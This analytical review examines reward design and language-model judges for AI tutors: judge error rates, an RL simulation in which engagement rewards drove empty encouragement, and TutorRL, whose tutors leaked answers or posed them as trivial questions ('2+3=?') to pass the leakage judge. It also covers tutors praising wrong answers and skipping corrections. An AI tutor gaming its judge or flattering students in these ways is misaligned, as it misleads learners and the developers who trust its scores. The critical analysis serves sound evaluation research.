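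The KMP-Bench judge agreed with experts on 89.8% of the criteria, based on 300 replies that Shi and colleagues sampled from three of the strongest models. That is good enough to separate strong tutors from weak ones, but it may not separate two strong ones. The judge put DeepSeek-V3 just ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the experts put them the other way round, though both gaps were tiny. The sample also provides little evidence about how well the judge detects false statements. At DeepSeek-V3's rate of about 0.7%, 300 replies would contain about two, and the judge could have missed both with almost no effect on its agreement figure.

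*Tackling the Root of Misinformation by Teaching Laypeople about Logical Fallacies* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a more demanding test. Its system, LFTutor, debates with people who believe a fallacious political argument. A judge, the open model QwQ-32B, checks each dialogue for eight faults, such as the tutor giving in to the student's argument. For each fault, the researchers tested the judge on 15 dialogues that people had passed and 15 they had failed, so a judge that passed everything would be right half the time. After the researchers rechecked the human labels, which were unreliable on such long and complicated debates, QwQ-32B was right at least 80% of the time on every fault.

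That is evidence that the judge can detect these faults, but getting 80% of 30 dialogues right allows six errors. If all six were false positives, the judge would have passed 40% of the bad dialogues. The test dialogues also came from an ordinary GPT-4o tutor, while the judge later graded LFTutor, whose style of argument is quite different.

All these comparisons treat human ratings as the standard, so it matters what people reward. *Large Language Models Approach Expert Pedagogical Quality in Math Tutoring* analyses 2,444 replies to student mistakes by an expert tutor, a novice and seven language models. Human annotators had marked whether each reply identified the mistake, located it, gave guidance and made the next step clear. On the total score, the larger models came close to the expert. The study then related the scores to features of the replies, comparing only replies to the same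 student:

| Feature of the reply | Association with the human rating |
|---|---|
| Varied vocabulary | +0.65 |
| Challenging the student to check their answer | +0.59 |
| Restating what the student said | +0.35 |
| Asking for the student's reasoning | +0.21 |
| Length | no clear association |
| Ease of reading | no clear association |
| Politeness | −0.16 |
| Language of action and control | −0.69 |

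Each number is a regression coefficient, the difference in rating associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in that feature, with the others held constant. The language models were wordier and more polite than the expert, and the annotators did not rate them higher for either. This counts against the idea that people are easily charmed by a warm reply, at least when their rubric covers substance. The negative figure for the language of action also makes sense given one of its highest-scoring examples, "Great job on your progress; let's tackle the next challenge together!", which is energetic but does not address a mistake.

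But varied vocabulary, which has the strongest positive association, is a surface feature and may just be a by-product of fuller explanations. A reward model trained on these ratings could still learn to score the vocabulary itself. It would then agree well with people until a tutor model started using varied words to explain the wrong thing. The figure for challenging the student is also unreliable, because the classifier that measured it did only slightly better than chance in a manual check. The ratings also cover only single replies and don't measure what students learned.

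### How a judge can miss every error and agree 95% of the time

Suppose 5% of a tutor's replies contain a content error. A judge accepts all of these and agrees with teachers about everything else. It agrees with them 95% of the time, although it has never caught an error. If training then raises the share of such replies to 40%, the same judge is wrong in 40% of cases. More generally:

disagreement = share of bad replies × false-positive rate + share of good replies × rate of wrongly rejecting them

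In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 language models judge feedback on 366 faulty programs by high-school students. Human experts had found about 7.5% of the feedback invalid, because it suggested something incorrect or referred to code that wasn't there. Most of the judges accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. A judge with exactly those rates would agree with the experts about 91% of the time, while one that accepted everything would agree about 92.5% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected the most invalid feedback, 53.5%, but it also rejected about one in six valid items.

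These judges date from 2025 or earlier, and the ones in MisconceptDialogue did much better, though on the different task of assessing a student's answer. Here is how three sets of error rates would play out:

| Judge | Accepts bad replies | Rejects good replies | Agreement if 5% are bad | Agreement if 40% are bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misses every error | 100% | 0% | 95% | 60% |
| Typical rates from Jain and colleagues | 75% | 4% | 92% | 68% |
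| GPT-5-mini's rates from Lee and colleagues | 16% | 4% | 95% | 91% |

When 5% of replies are bad, a useless judge that approves every reply scores 95%, the same as a fairly good judge. Their scores differ noticeably only when bad replies are common.

The 40% figure is an assumption. Errors become more common when something that comes with them raises the score, as the praise does in Reply B, and not simply because the judge misses them. The table also assumes, optimistically, that the false-positive rate stays fixed, but that rate can rise during training, as it did with the decimal-sum checker.

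A sample can also be skewed in the other direction. Lee and colleagues had five models judge whether a student's answer was wrong. Adding the earlier conversation improved every model's score on two datasets containing only wrong answers, but lowered every model's score on a third, where three-quarters of the answers were right. The added context had made the models more likely to call an answer incorrect, which raised their scores on the datasets with no correct answers.

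### What a validation set must contain

Testing a judge first requires enough bad replies. A random sample of 100 replies with a 5% error rate contains about five. Even if the judge catches all five, its true false-positive rate (the share of bad replies it passes) could be as high as 45%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Showing that the rate is below 5% takes 59 bad replies without a single miss, and a developer would need to label nearly 1,200 random replies to find that many. Deliberately collecting or writing bad replies takes less labelling. It also helps to report the false-positive rate separately for false statements, confirmed mistakes, wrong diagnoses and answer handover, because a judge may detect one kind of error well and another very poorly.

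The bad replies also need to sound good. Reply C, which gave 1/3 as the sum of 1/2 and 1/3, could go into the set alongside a copy that corrects only the arithmetic. A judge that scores the two alike isn't checking the arithmetic. Good replies written plainly, like Reply A, belong in the set too, because a judge could otherwise pass the test by marking down anything cheerful. Whoever labels the replies has to work through the mathematics, since KMP-Bench's builders overlooked an invalid argument in one of their own reference replies.

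Finally, the replies have to include some that the tutor model produces during training, particularly those the judge scores highest. If the tutor has learned to make an error that the judge rewards, the error will appear in those replies.

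## A simulated tutor rewarded for engagement

A score can mislead even if the grader makes no mistakes, because the score may measure something other than learning. Engagement is a common example. An online platform can count messages and completed tasks as they happen, but it needs a test to find out what a student has learned. Olukola and Rahimi (2026), in *Pedagogical Safety in Educational Reinforcement Learning*, built a simulation that tracks engagement and learning separately, and trained tutors on one, the other, or a mixture.

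### Eight actions and four rewards

The tutor in this simulation is a neural network that picks one of eight actions at each step, such as giving a hint or assigning an exercise. It is not a language model and doesn't write any text. The simulated learner is studying 27 Python concepts, and after each action, formulas update the learner's engagement and their mastery of each concept, which runs from 0 to 1. Encouraging the learner can raise engagement by 0.8, more than any other action, but never raises mastery.

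There are four versions of the tutor:

- The engagement tutor earns reward only for raising engagement.
- The mastery tutor earns reward only for raising mastery.
- The mixed tutor earns 0.3 × engagement + 0.5 × mastery + 0.2 × appropriateness. The last term is 0.5 if the action suits the learner's state and −1 if it doesn't.
- The constrained tutor has the same reward as the mixed tutor, but two rules limit which actions it can pick.

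Each tutor taught struggling, average and advanced learners, with ten sessions of 150 interactions for each type. Across all the tutors, there were 120 sessions and 18,000 interactions. The table shows how often each tutor chose each action, as a percentage of its choices. "Demand" is the researchers' rating, from 0 to 1, of how much thinking the action requires of the learner.

| Action | Demand | Engagement tutor | Mastery tutor | Mixed tutor | Constrained tutor |
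|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encourage | 0.0 | 25.8 | 1.9 | 32.6 | 12.2 |
| Explain simply | 0.2 | 16.6 | 27.3 | 13.0 | 12.2 |
| Give a hint | 0.3 | 26.8 | 7.5 | 6.2 | 14.2 |
| Explain in detail | 0.4 | 3.3 | 40.2 | 5.7 | 13.5 |
| Assess knowledge | 0.5 | 2.6 | 2.7 | 5.0 | 10.9 |
| Give an example | 0.5 | 20.6 | 11.0 | 30.0 | 18.4 |
| Assign an exercise | 0.8 | 3.1 | 3.7 | 4.8 | 10.0 |
| Set a challenge | 1.0 | 1.3 | 5.7 | 2.8 | 8.6 |

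The engagement tutor hardly ever set exercises or challenges, as one would expect. But the mixed tutor encouraged the learner even more often than the engagement tutor did, although mastery carried half the weight in its reward.

### Why half the weight was not enough

The simulation triples engagement changes and multiplies mastery changes by 100 before applying the mixed tutor's reward weights. Olukola and Rahimi leave out this scaling when they suggest that encouragement earns a dependable 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24, while the mastery gain from teaching is often small or uncertain. With the scaling, encouragement earns up to 0.3 × 3 × 0.8 = 0.72. A typical teaching action raises mastery by about 0.01, which earns 0.5 × 100 × 0.01 = 0.50. Encouragement can therefore earn much more despite mastery's 50% weight, because the reward also depends on the size of the numbers being weighted. This comparison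 is incomplete, since teaching actions can also raise engagement.

It is less clear that adding mastery to the reward made the problem *worse*. The gap between 32.6% and 25.8% is about 300 actions, or two sessions' worth. In some sessions, a variant of the constrained tutor repeated a single action almost from start to finish, and in one of them that action was encouragement. Two or three more sessions of near-constant encouragement would be enough to explain the gap.

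The evidence that learners suffered is also weak, although the simulation shows a clear change in what the tutor does. Over a session, average mastery across the 27 concepts rose by 0.010 to 0.016 with the mixed tutor, depending on the type of learner, and by 0.013 to 0.022 with the constrained one. The differences between the two tutors are not statistically significant. In the paper's appendix, the mixed tutor is slightly ahead for struggling and average learners, which contradicts the main results. Struggling learners mastered no concepts with any of the tutors.

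### Four constraints, two of them enforced

Olukola and Rahimi define safe teaching by four constraints:

- **Prerequisites.** The tutor may teach a concept only if the learner's mastery of every concept it directly builds on is at least 0.5.
- **Progress.** Over any ten interactions, mastery of the concepts the learner is ready for but hasn't yet mastered must rise by at least 0.0023 on average.
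- **Cognitive demand.** The average demand of any ten consecutive actions must be at least 0.4.
- **Engagement tied to mastery.** The running total of engagement reward may be at most 1.2 times the total for mastery, after rescaling both to run from 0 to 1.

The simulation enforced the prerequisite and demand rules during training by restricting which actions the constrained tutor could choose. It measured the other two rules only afterwards, from the session logs, so they did not affect what any tutor learned.

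The demand rule allows encouragement. Five encouragements and five exercises average exactly 0.4, which passes. The progress threshold is a relative standard. At its initial value of 0.02, every tutor failed every time, so the researchers lowered it until the mastery tutor failed only a quarter of the time.

### Measuring the severity of reward hacking

Reward hacking requires both a high reward and bad teaching, so the Reward Hacking Severity Index multiplies the two:

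index = (tutor's total reward ÷ highest total reward of any tutor) × violation score

violation score = √((p² + d² + e²) ÷ 3)

Here p, d and e are the shares of checks in which the tutor broke the progress, demand and engagement constraints, respectively. The prerequisite rule is not included.

| | Engagement tutor | Mastery tutor | Mixed tutor | Constrained tutor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress (p) | 0.538 | 0.250 | 0.517 | 0.214 |
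| Demand (d) | 0.708 | 0.391 | 0.580 | 0.058 |
| Engagement tied to mastery (e) | 0.677 | 0.329 | 0.704 | 0.345 |
| Violation score | 0.645 | 0.328 | 0.606 | 0.237 |
| Share of highest reward | 1.000 | 0.319 | 0.524 | 0.433 |
| **Index** | **0.645** | **0.105** | **0.317** | **0.102** |

The engagement tutor scores 0.645 (1.000 × 0.645), the mixed tutor 0.317, and the constrained tutor 0.102 (0.433 × 0.237), about two-thirds less than the mixed tutor. The mastery tutor has no rules but does about as well as the constrained tutor, and the difference is not statistically significant.

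One reason to be careful with this ranking is that the index includes the demand constraint, which the simulation forced only the constrained tutor to respect. Without demand, the average of the other two measures is 0.611 for the engagement tutor, 0.324 for the mixed tutor, 0.124 for the constrained tutor and 0.093 for the mastery tutor. The constrained tutor now ranks behind the mastery tutor, but it still does far better than the mixed tutor on two measures that the simulation didn't enforce, so the rules improved more than the demand measure.

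The rewards are also in different units. The engagement tutor's total counts engagement, and the mastery tutor's counts mastery multiplied by 100. If the simulation had multiplied by 300 instead, the mastery tutor's index would be about 0.31 for the same teaching. The mixed tutor's index is half the engagement tutor's, but its violation score is almost as high (0.606 against 0.645), so nearly all of the apparent improvement comes from comparing totals in different units.

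Finally, much depends on the demand ratings. Olukola and Rahimi based them on established frameworks for classifying learning activities. Those frameworks support ranking the actions but not measuring precise distances between them, which a minimum average requires. When they rescored the same sessions with the ratings between 0 and 1 lowered by 20%, the constrained tutor broke the demand rule 74% of the time instead of 6%, because it had been staying just above the threshold. Its index doubled to 0.202, worse than the mastery tutor's 0.175. The engagement tutor came last and the mixed tutor second to last in every variation they tried, so that part of the ranking is solid within the simulation.

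### Removing one rule at a time

Olukola and Rahimi ran ablations, removing one part of the system at a time to find out what it contributed. Without the demand rule, the constrained tutor's index rose from 0.102 to 0.264, and some sessions became repetitive. In one session, 137 of 150 actions were simple explanations. Another had 140 examples, and a third had 133 encouragements. Without the prerequisite rule, the index rose to 0.240. Olukola and Rahimi conclude that the demand rule is the most important safeguard.

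The data don't really support ranking the two rules. The difference between the ablations is not statistically significant, and the demand rule alone could not have prevented the session with 140 examples, since an example has a demand of 0.5 and passes. Without the prerequisite rule, the tutor also broke the demand rule 60.4% of the time, even though that rule was supposedly still active. The researchers attribute this to a less varied choice of actions, but a working filter should have blocked low-demand sequences whatever caused them. Perhaps switching off the prerequisites also disabled part of the filter. The ablation is decent evidence that the two rules work together, but it doesn't reliably show how much each contributes.

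### Engagement and learning outside the simulation

*MC-CPO* (2026), Olukola and Rahimi's follow-up, looks for the same gap between engagement and learning in logs from real platforms. On Junyi Academy, a Taiwanese site, 26.5% of the interactions analysed were correct answers that did not raise the student's recorded mastery. On a Chinese mathematics platform, the figure was 3.1%. A student may already know the material, or a platform may require several correct answers before it raises its estimate, so these numbers don't show that students learned nothing. They also don't show that a tutor trained on engagement caused the gap.

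The follow-up also trained new simulated tutors on environments built from these logs. Its results for the Chinese platform need checking, because the unconstrained tutor's reward, index and three constraint costs all match the figures from an earlier, purely artificial environment.

*Learning to Prompt* (Chang, Hogan and colleagues, 2026) is more informative because it studied a deployed language-model tutor, used by 359 Dutch high-school students. The study trained a program to choose among 20 teaching prompts for the tutor. A judge, GPT-5-mini, scored each conversation on 14 yes/no features. Two of them, answering at least two questions and sending at least four substantive messages, make up about a fifth of the maximum score.

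With simulated students, the program had favoured a prompt that has the student explain the topic to the tutor. With real students, it came to favour "Coach", a prompt that has the tutor open every reply with praise or acknowledgement. Coach conversations scored 0.622 on average, compared with 0.558 for the earlier favourite. But students were no more likely to go on to the exercises when the program used its top choice than with the company's standard prompt (19.1% compared with 19.6%), and their accuracy on the exercises did not differ significantly.

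This looks like the simulation's result occurring in a real product, but the praise may not be the cause. The Coach prompt also includes an instruction to give step-by-step guidance, which the judge rewards directly. Few students did the exercises, so the study could easily have missed a real gain in learning.

Olukola and Rahimi also assume that encouragement teaches nothing. They call this a worst case, since a kind word at the right moment can keep a struggling learner going. *Reinforcement Learning Tutor Better Supported Lower Performers in a Math Task* (Ruan, Nie and colleagues, 2023) describes a tutor for primary-school children with a similar menu of hints, guided prompts, acknowledgement and encouragement. Its reward, however, was based mainly on improvement from one test to the next, with a large penalty if the child quit. In one exchange, a child asked whether to multiply or divide,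 received only encouragement, and then solved the problem. The child might have managed anyway, and on average the children did not improve significantly more than a control group with no tutor. Still, this reward favours encouragement mainly when it helps the child learn or keep going.

### What carries over to tutors that write

Rewards for language-model tutors contain similar components. *PEARL* (2026) includes emotional support among eight graded dimensions, and *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues* (2025) recommends adding estimates of students' feelings and engagement to the reward. Including these is reasonable, but their weights need the same scrutiny as in the simulation. Suppose correctness carries half the weight in a rubric, but the judge gives nearly every reply the same mark for it. GRPO trains on differences in reward between replies,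 and these would then come mostly from the other criteria. A penalty can be too small in the same way, which matters for TutorRL, a maths tutor whose reward combines credit for the student getting the answer with a penalty.

In the simulation, though, encouraging the learner uses up a turn that could have gone to teaching, whereas a language model can praise and explain in the same message. It could therefore end up praising the learner in every reply instead of a third of them. Tio and colleagues saw roughly this in their trained tutor, which opened almost every turn with praise. The main danger then is praise for a wrong answer rather than a wasted turn. The simulation cannot represent this because its tutor never comments on the student's work.

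The constraints are also harder to enforce on a language model. The simulated tutor's actions come with a label and a demand rating, so checking a rule takes simple arithmetic. A language model's "hint" may give away the answer, and its "challenge" may contain a false statement, so checking them requires reading the text. *The Assistance Dilemma* (2026) requires a tutor to say nothing false and not to hand over the solution, and relies on a language-model judge to check both. The judge's false-positive rate limits how strict such a rule can be.

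Rewarding results instead of engagement removes the incentive for empty praise, but the tutor will still favour whatever raises the score fastest. *AdaTutor* (Ambati, Srivastava and Chaturvedi, 2026) trained a language model to pick one of six teaching strategies and write the reply, using examples of whichever strategy most often led a simulated student to solve the problem. On a set of school maths problems, the tutor opened with a worked example of a similar problem 80.5% of the time. That may well be good teaching, but the score measures only whether the student solves the current problem, not whether they could solve the next one without help.

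## TutorRL, a maths tutor rewarded when the student gets the answer

TutorRL earns its main reward much as AdaTutor does, when a simulated student solves the problem it has just discussed with the tutor. *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving* (Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and the name comes from the downloadable model, eth-nlped's *TutorRL-7B*. Other researchers have since reused, criticised and replaced parts of the reward, so TutorRL is best read as a starting point. The formula, the judges' prompts and several sample lessons are public, so readers can check which behaviour the reward encourages.

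### From a maths problem to a reward

The tutor is Qwen2.5-7B, the same open model that Tio and colleagues trained. The simulated student is Llama-3.1-8B, a model of similar size that does not change during training. They discuss 10,000 school and competition problems, each with a single numerical answer. The researchers kept another 500 for testing. On its own, the student solves about 25% of these problems and the tutor about 66%. The tutor receives the problem but not the answer, so it often has to teach a problem it would get wrong itself.

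Training repeats four steps:

1. The tutor and student hold eight separate conversations about the same problem, each up to 16 turns long. Either the student opens with an attempted solution or the tutor speaks first.
2. After each conversation, the student writes eight full solutions with the whole conversation still in view. The share that reach the right answer is the solve rate.
3. A judge, Qwen2.5-14B, reads the conversation under two prompts, one for answer leakage and one for helpfulness, and gives two verdicts under each. The conversation passes only if all four verdicts are "accept".
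4. GRPO compares the eight rewards and adjusts the tutor.

Leaving aside small bonuses and penalties for format, the reward is:

reward = solve rate − λ (if any verdict is "reject")

The penalty weight λ (lambda) sets how much a rejection lowers the reward. When λ is zero, the reward depends only on the student's final answers. A training run takes about two days, costs roughly $400, and needs no human labelling beyond the problems and their answers.

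The leakage prompt tells the judge to reject a tutor that gives the answer upfront, reveals all the key steps in one message, or works through the solution without involving the student. The helpfulness prompt has a misleading name. It tells the judge to consider *only* style, conciseness, language, realism and appropriateness, and to reject long messages, tutors who do most of the talking, and switches into another language. That makes it a surface judge by design. Neither prompt contains the correct answer or asks whether the tutor's mathematics is right. (The judge in *PEARL*, a later system, does get a reference solution.)

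Correctness therefore affects the reward only through the solve rate, which can fail to distinguish between lessons when the student never gets the answer. Suppose all eight conversations end in wrong answers and λ is 0.75. Six conversations pass the judge and earn 0, while two fail and earn −0.75. GRPO gives the six an advantage of +0.58, so it reinforces mathematically useless lessons because they are concise and don't reveal the answer. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues don't report how often this happened, but it was probably not rare, since the tutor fails a third of the problems.

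### When guiding pays better than telling

Suppose a student who is given the answer always solves the problem, while a student who gets good guidance solves it 60% of the time. Without a penalty for giving the answer, the tutor's average reward is 1.0 for giving it and 0.6 for guiding, so the tutor learns to give the answer.

With a perfect judge, telling earns 1 − λ and guiding still earns 0.6. Guiding wins once λ exceeds 0.4. If the judge misses half of the handovers, the average penalty for telling is only 0.5 × λ, and λ has to exceed 0.8. The judge may also reject some good lessons, which gives the general condition:

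λ > (solve rate from telling − solve rate from guiding) ÷ (share of handovers rejected − share of guided lessons rejected)

If a judge catches half of the handovers and wrongly rejects a tenth of the guided lessons, λ must be above 1.0. Requiring four acceptances catches more handovers but also rejects more good lessons.

These thresholds describe averages, and GRPO rewards individual conversations. Here is a group of eight with λ set to 1, comfortably above the threshold of 0.8 for a judge that misses half of the handovers but rejects no good lessons:

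| Conversation | Number | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guides the student | 4 | 0.6 | +0.14 |
| Tells, and the judge notices | 2 | 0.0 | −1.54 |
| Tells, and the judge misses it | 2 | 1.0 | +1.26 |

Handovers that the judge misses get nine times the advantage of good guidance. This does little harm if the misses are random, but if the judge consistently overlooks one kind of handover, the tutor can learn to use that kind. Raising λ won't help, because the penalty is never applied to handovers the judge misses.

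Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues noticed a possible case of satisfying the judge while teaching badly in tutors trained with a low penalty. Besides stating solutions outright, these tutors sometimes posed part of the answer as a question, such as "2+3=?", despite a prompt instructing them not to reveal the answer. The tutor has already chosen the method and found both numbers, so the student only has to add them. This can pass for guidance because the tutor asks a question and the student supplies the "5". The researchers noticed this while reading sample lessons, so it is unclear how common it was or how often the judge accepted it.

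### What the penalty changed

The table shows results on the 500 test problems. The gain is the rise in the student's solve rate, in percentage points. Gemma3-27B, a judge from a different model family, checked whether each dialogue leaked the solution. Ped-RM, the reward model from *MathTutorBench*, scored how teacher-like the replies were.

| Tutor | Gain | Dialogues with a leak | Ped-RM |
|---|---|---|---|
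| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 11.3 | 29.3% | −0.2 |
| λ = 0 | 36.2 | 89.5% | −2.8 |
| λ = 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1% | 2.7 |
| λ = 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% | 3.9 |
| λ = 1.0 | 24.7 | 18.4% | 3.2 |
| λ = 1.25 | 29.1 | 15.1% | 3.6 |
| λ = 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% | 4.4 |
| No reward for solving | 7.6 | 3.4% | 3.9 |
| LearnLM 2.0 Flash | 4.3 | 0.9% | 6.8 |

With λ at zero, the tutor gave the solution away in nine dialogues out of ten. The student solved about 60% of the problems, not far below the tutor's own 66%, as one would expect from a student copying a fallible tutor. Setting λ to 1.5 nearly eliminated the leaks but lowered the solve rate by 15 points. The tutor trained with this setting still beat the untrained model on all three measures.

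The effect of λ is uneven, though. Leaks rose when λ went from 0.75 to 1.0, and a λ of 1.25 did better than 1.0 on every measure. The table has only one result per setting, so differences between neighbouring rows may be due to chance.

The leak figures also depend on what counts as a leak. Gemma3-27B, though a different model from the training judge, used the same leakage prompt, so both would tend to miss leaks that fall outside the prompt's definition. *The Assistance Dilemma* re-tested TutorRL-7B in 2026 with a stricter definition and a different tutor prompt, and found that it gave away the solution in 83% of dialogues, compared with 93% for its untrained base model.

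The student takes its test with the tutor's words still visible, so copying the answer counts as success. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues interpret the table as a trade-off between student success and good teaching, and the numbers do show one, but some of the 15 points lost at λ = 1.5 may never have been learning. LearnLM's small gain is hard to interpret for the same reason. LearnLM may withhold too much help, as the researchers suggest, or it may leave the student nothing to copy. They acknowledge that a proper test would be delayed and would check whether the student can transfer what it learned. EDUARDO, the 2026 successor, partly meets that standard by testing the student on a new problem with the tutor's words hidden.

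### A "good example" with the wrong answer

In one sample problem, someone using a calculator means to press the x² key but presses √x by mistake and gets 9. The task is to find what the answer should have been. Since √81 = 9, they had entered 81, and the correct key would have given 81² = 6,561.

A tutor trained with λ = 0.75 tells the student that the original number must be 9² and asks what 9² is. As in the "2+3=?" case, the tutor has done the reasoning and left the student a small calculation. The student says 81. The tutor then says that the correct answer would have been 81, adds that it is not giving the answer away, and asks for the answer. The student repeats 81, and the tutor replies, "Perfect, Sam! You've figured it out on your own."

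In one lesson, TutorRL gave away the answer to a problem and got it wrong. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues nevertheless present the lesson as a good example of guiding a student without telling. Their bad example is DeepSeek-V3 solving the same problem in full, which did the student's work but left the student with the correct answer, 6,561.

The solve-rate reward would probably have scored this lesson more accurately than its human readers did. Despite its faults, the solve rate is the only part of TutorRL's reward that uses an answer key. A student who came away believing the answer was 81 would fail the final test, and the lesson would earn nothing.

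### How Ped-RM learned to score a reply

TutorRL's training never used Ped-RM, so the benchmark is an independent check, though only partly, because several of the same researchers built both. *MathTutorBench* describes training Ped-RM, a small model with 1.5 billion parameters, on about 8,100 pairs of replies from two sources.

About 4,500 pairs come from the tutoring replies that Maurya and colleagues annotated on eight dimensions. The preferred reply in each pair has more good marks, with every dimension counted equally. The other 3,600 or so come from MathDial, a collection of conversations between human teachers and simulated students. There the preferred reply is a teacher's early attempt to probe or focus the student's thinking, and the rejected one is part of a worked solution. A model could separate most of the MathDial pairs by form, without checking whether the teacher's question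 suits the student's mistake.

Counting good marks can also favour a confident misdiagnosis. *Towards Reward Modeling for AI Tutors in Math Mistake Remediation* (Petukhova and Kochmar, 2026) discusses a student who answers 99 to 6 × 9 + 2. One reply reminds the student to multiply before adding, and it gets good marks on all eight dimensions. Another, "Great try! What was your first step?", gets good marks on six. Human annotators preferred the second reply because it gets the student to reason. The first reply also corrects a mistake that the student probably didn't make, since adding first would give 6 × 11 = 66, not 99.

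Ped-RM scores a reply using the problem, the conversation so far, a reference solution if there is one, and the reply itself. It never gets the student's response to the reply, so the score can't reflect whether the reply helped.

In its original test, Ped-RM picked experts' rewrites over novice tutors' replies 84% of the time. General-purpose reward models did only slightly better than chance. But many of the novice replies were generic, like "try again", which made the test fairly easy. Petukhova and Kochmar also tried Ped-RM on 414 pairs of replies that people had ranked. It agreed with the human rankings 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, though it may have seen some of those replies in training.

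In one problem from the benchmark, Margaret is making 2 sandwiches for each of 24 people. Each sandwich takes one croissant, and 12 croissants cost $8, so she will spend $32. A student correctly works out that she is making 48 sandwiches, but then assumes that each one takes two croissants and gets $64.

| What the reply does | Ped-RM score |
|---|---|
| Praises the student's "clear reasoning" and ignores the mistake | −5.09 |
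| Confirms that $64 is correct | −4.25 |
| Gives part of the correct calculation | −1.91 |
| Asks how many sandwiches Margaret needs, which the student already knows | 4.59 |
| Asks why the student multiplied 24 by 2, which was correct | 7.47 |
| Asks how many croissants each sandwich needs, which is where the mistake is | 7.66 |

Ped-RM clearly responds to more than warm tone. It gives effusive praise for a wrong answer the lowest score in the table, and it would presumably mark down Reply B in the fraction example too. But it barely distinguishes a question about the mistake from a question about a correct step. The benchmark's own annotation has the same problem, since it describes both questions as targeting "the exact error step". One example can't establish how often this happens, but it shows that a reply can get almost full credit for an unhelpful question.

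### Better at sounding like a teacher, no better at finding the mistake

*MathTutorBench* has separate tasks for teaching style and for understanding the student. In the scaffolding task, a model writes the tutor's next reply, and its win rate is the share of its replies that Ped-RM scores above a human teacher's. In mistake location, the model reads a student's solution and gives the number of the first wrong step, or 0 if every step is right. In mistake correction, the model reads a conversation in which the student got a problem wrong, then solves the problem itself.

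| Task | Untrained | λ = 0 | λ = 0.75 | λ = 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaffolding win rate, simple prompt | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| Scaffolding win rate, detailed prompt | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Deciding whether a solution is wrong | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Mistake location | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| Mistake correction | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Solving a problem alone | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.83 |

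Training with λ = 1.25 raised the scaffolding win rate from 0.37 to 0.57. Mistake location fell from 0.39 to 0.35, and mistake correction rose only from 0.04 to 0.05. The tutor got much better at producing replies that Ped-RM scores highly, but did not improve comparably at locating or correcting mistakes.

The detailed prompt (second row) tells the model to be supportive, ask guiding questions and avoid overwhelming the student. It raised the untrained model's win rate from 0.37 to 0.60, slightly more than the whole training run achieved under the simple prompt. A paragraph of instructions can't have given the model much new ability to analyse mistakes. This suggests that the win rate mostly rewards a way of replying that the model could already produce on request.

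Most of the fall in mistake location had already happened at λ = 0, where the tutor mainly gave away answers and its win rate hardly changed. Between λ = 0 and λ = 1.25, the win rate rose by 0.18 while mistake location fell by only 0.01, so there is little evidence that learning the style made the diagnosis worse.

Even the small fall in mistake location may not be a loss of skill. In the task that asks whether a solution is wrong, half of the solutions are correct, and the location task appears to use the same set. If so, a model that always answered "no mistake" would score about 0.5 on location, better than any tutor in the table. A tutor that became more willing to report mistakes could improve slightly at deciding whether a solution is wrong and lose points on location, which is the pattern here. Another model's scores fit this explanation. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues fine-tuned a copy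 of Qwen2.5-7B to imitate conversations that the judges had accepted. Its location score rose to 0.45, while its score for deciding whether a solution was wrong fell sharply to 0.27, perhaps because it had stopped reporting mistakes.

The mistake-correction scores are difficult to interpret. A model that solves 87% of problems alone but only 4% after reading a student's wrong solution may be adopting the student's error, or it may be answering as a tutor would, with guidance but no final answer, which would count as a failure. With scores this close to zero, the task can't show whether training made the model worse at correcting mistakes.

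These tasks also test diagnosis outside a lesson. A tutor that can't name the wrong step from a written solution might still find it by asking the student questions, and the benchmark wouldn't detect that. In one published lesson, a TutorRL variant that writes private notes before each reply diagnoses a mistake correctly. The problem is to find the smallest m for which a² + b² ≤ m holds for every roll of two dice, and the answer is 6² + 6² = 72. The student miscalculates the distance from the origin to the double six, (6, 6), and answers 37. In its notes, the tutor works out that the student has the wrong maximum distance, and it then asks the student to check that distance without giving the answer. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues didn't measure how often TutorRL's questions were aimed at the actual mistake, and that figure can't be worked out from the solve rate, the judges' assessments or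 Ped-RM's score.

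## Teaching rubrics with and without a veto for errors

TutorRL's reward accounts for correctness only through the simulated student's final answers, so it has no check on correctness in subjects without a single checkable answer. A developer can instead have the judge assess correctness directly. If the reward adds the judge's correctness score to its scores on other criteria, a reply can make up for an error with high marks elsewhere. Under a veto, one error overrides all the other marks.

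### Two shortcuts on a simulated ward round

In *ClinTutor-R1*, He, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a tutor to lead groups of medical students through a case, as a senior doctor does on a ward round. The tutor is a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model that reads images and text. Simulated students, usually three, each give an opinion about a simulated patient. The tutor writes private notes on each student and the group, then sends the whole group one message, ideally a question that moves them towards the diagnosis.

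In early experiments with generic "education quality" rewards, the tutor learned two shortcuts. When the reward emphasised whether the group reached the right diagnosis, the tutor announced the diagnosis early, much as TutorRL gave away answers when λ was zero. When the reward emphasised friendliness, the tutor became overly agreeable and sometimes softened or skipped a correction after a student had drawn a dangerous conclusion. He and colleagues don't report how often either happened.

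The five-point reward that Tio and colleagues used leaves out correctness and is open to the second shortcut. The five qualities it rewards, such as stimulating curiosity and adapting to the learner, come from an evaluation by Google's LearnLM team and are reasonable to want in a tutor. A judge might withhold the point for adapting to the learner when a tutor ignores an obvious mistake, but the rubric doesn't require it to.

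Tio and colleagues blame their tutor's "agreeable inaccuracies" on a reward that favours "That's a good try" over "That's not correct". But encouragement isn't one of the five qualities the judge scored either, so any such preference must have come from how the judge interpreted those qualities or from habits the model already had.

This tutor never taught a human learner, and Tio and colleagues decided against deploying it. They didn't measure whether even the simulated students learned anything from it. (The tutor with good results in the main part of their paper is a different system.)

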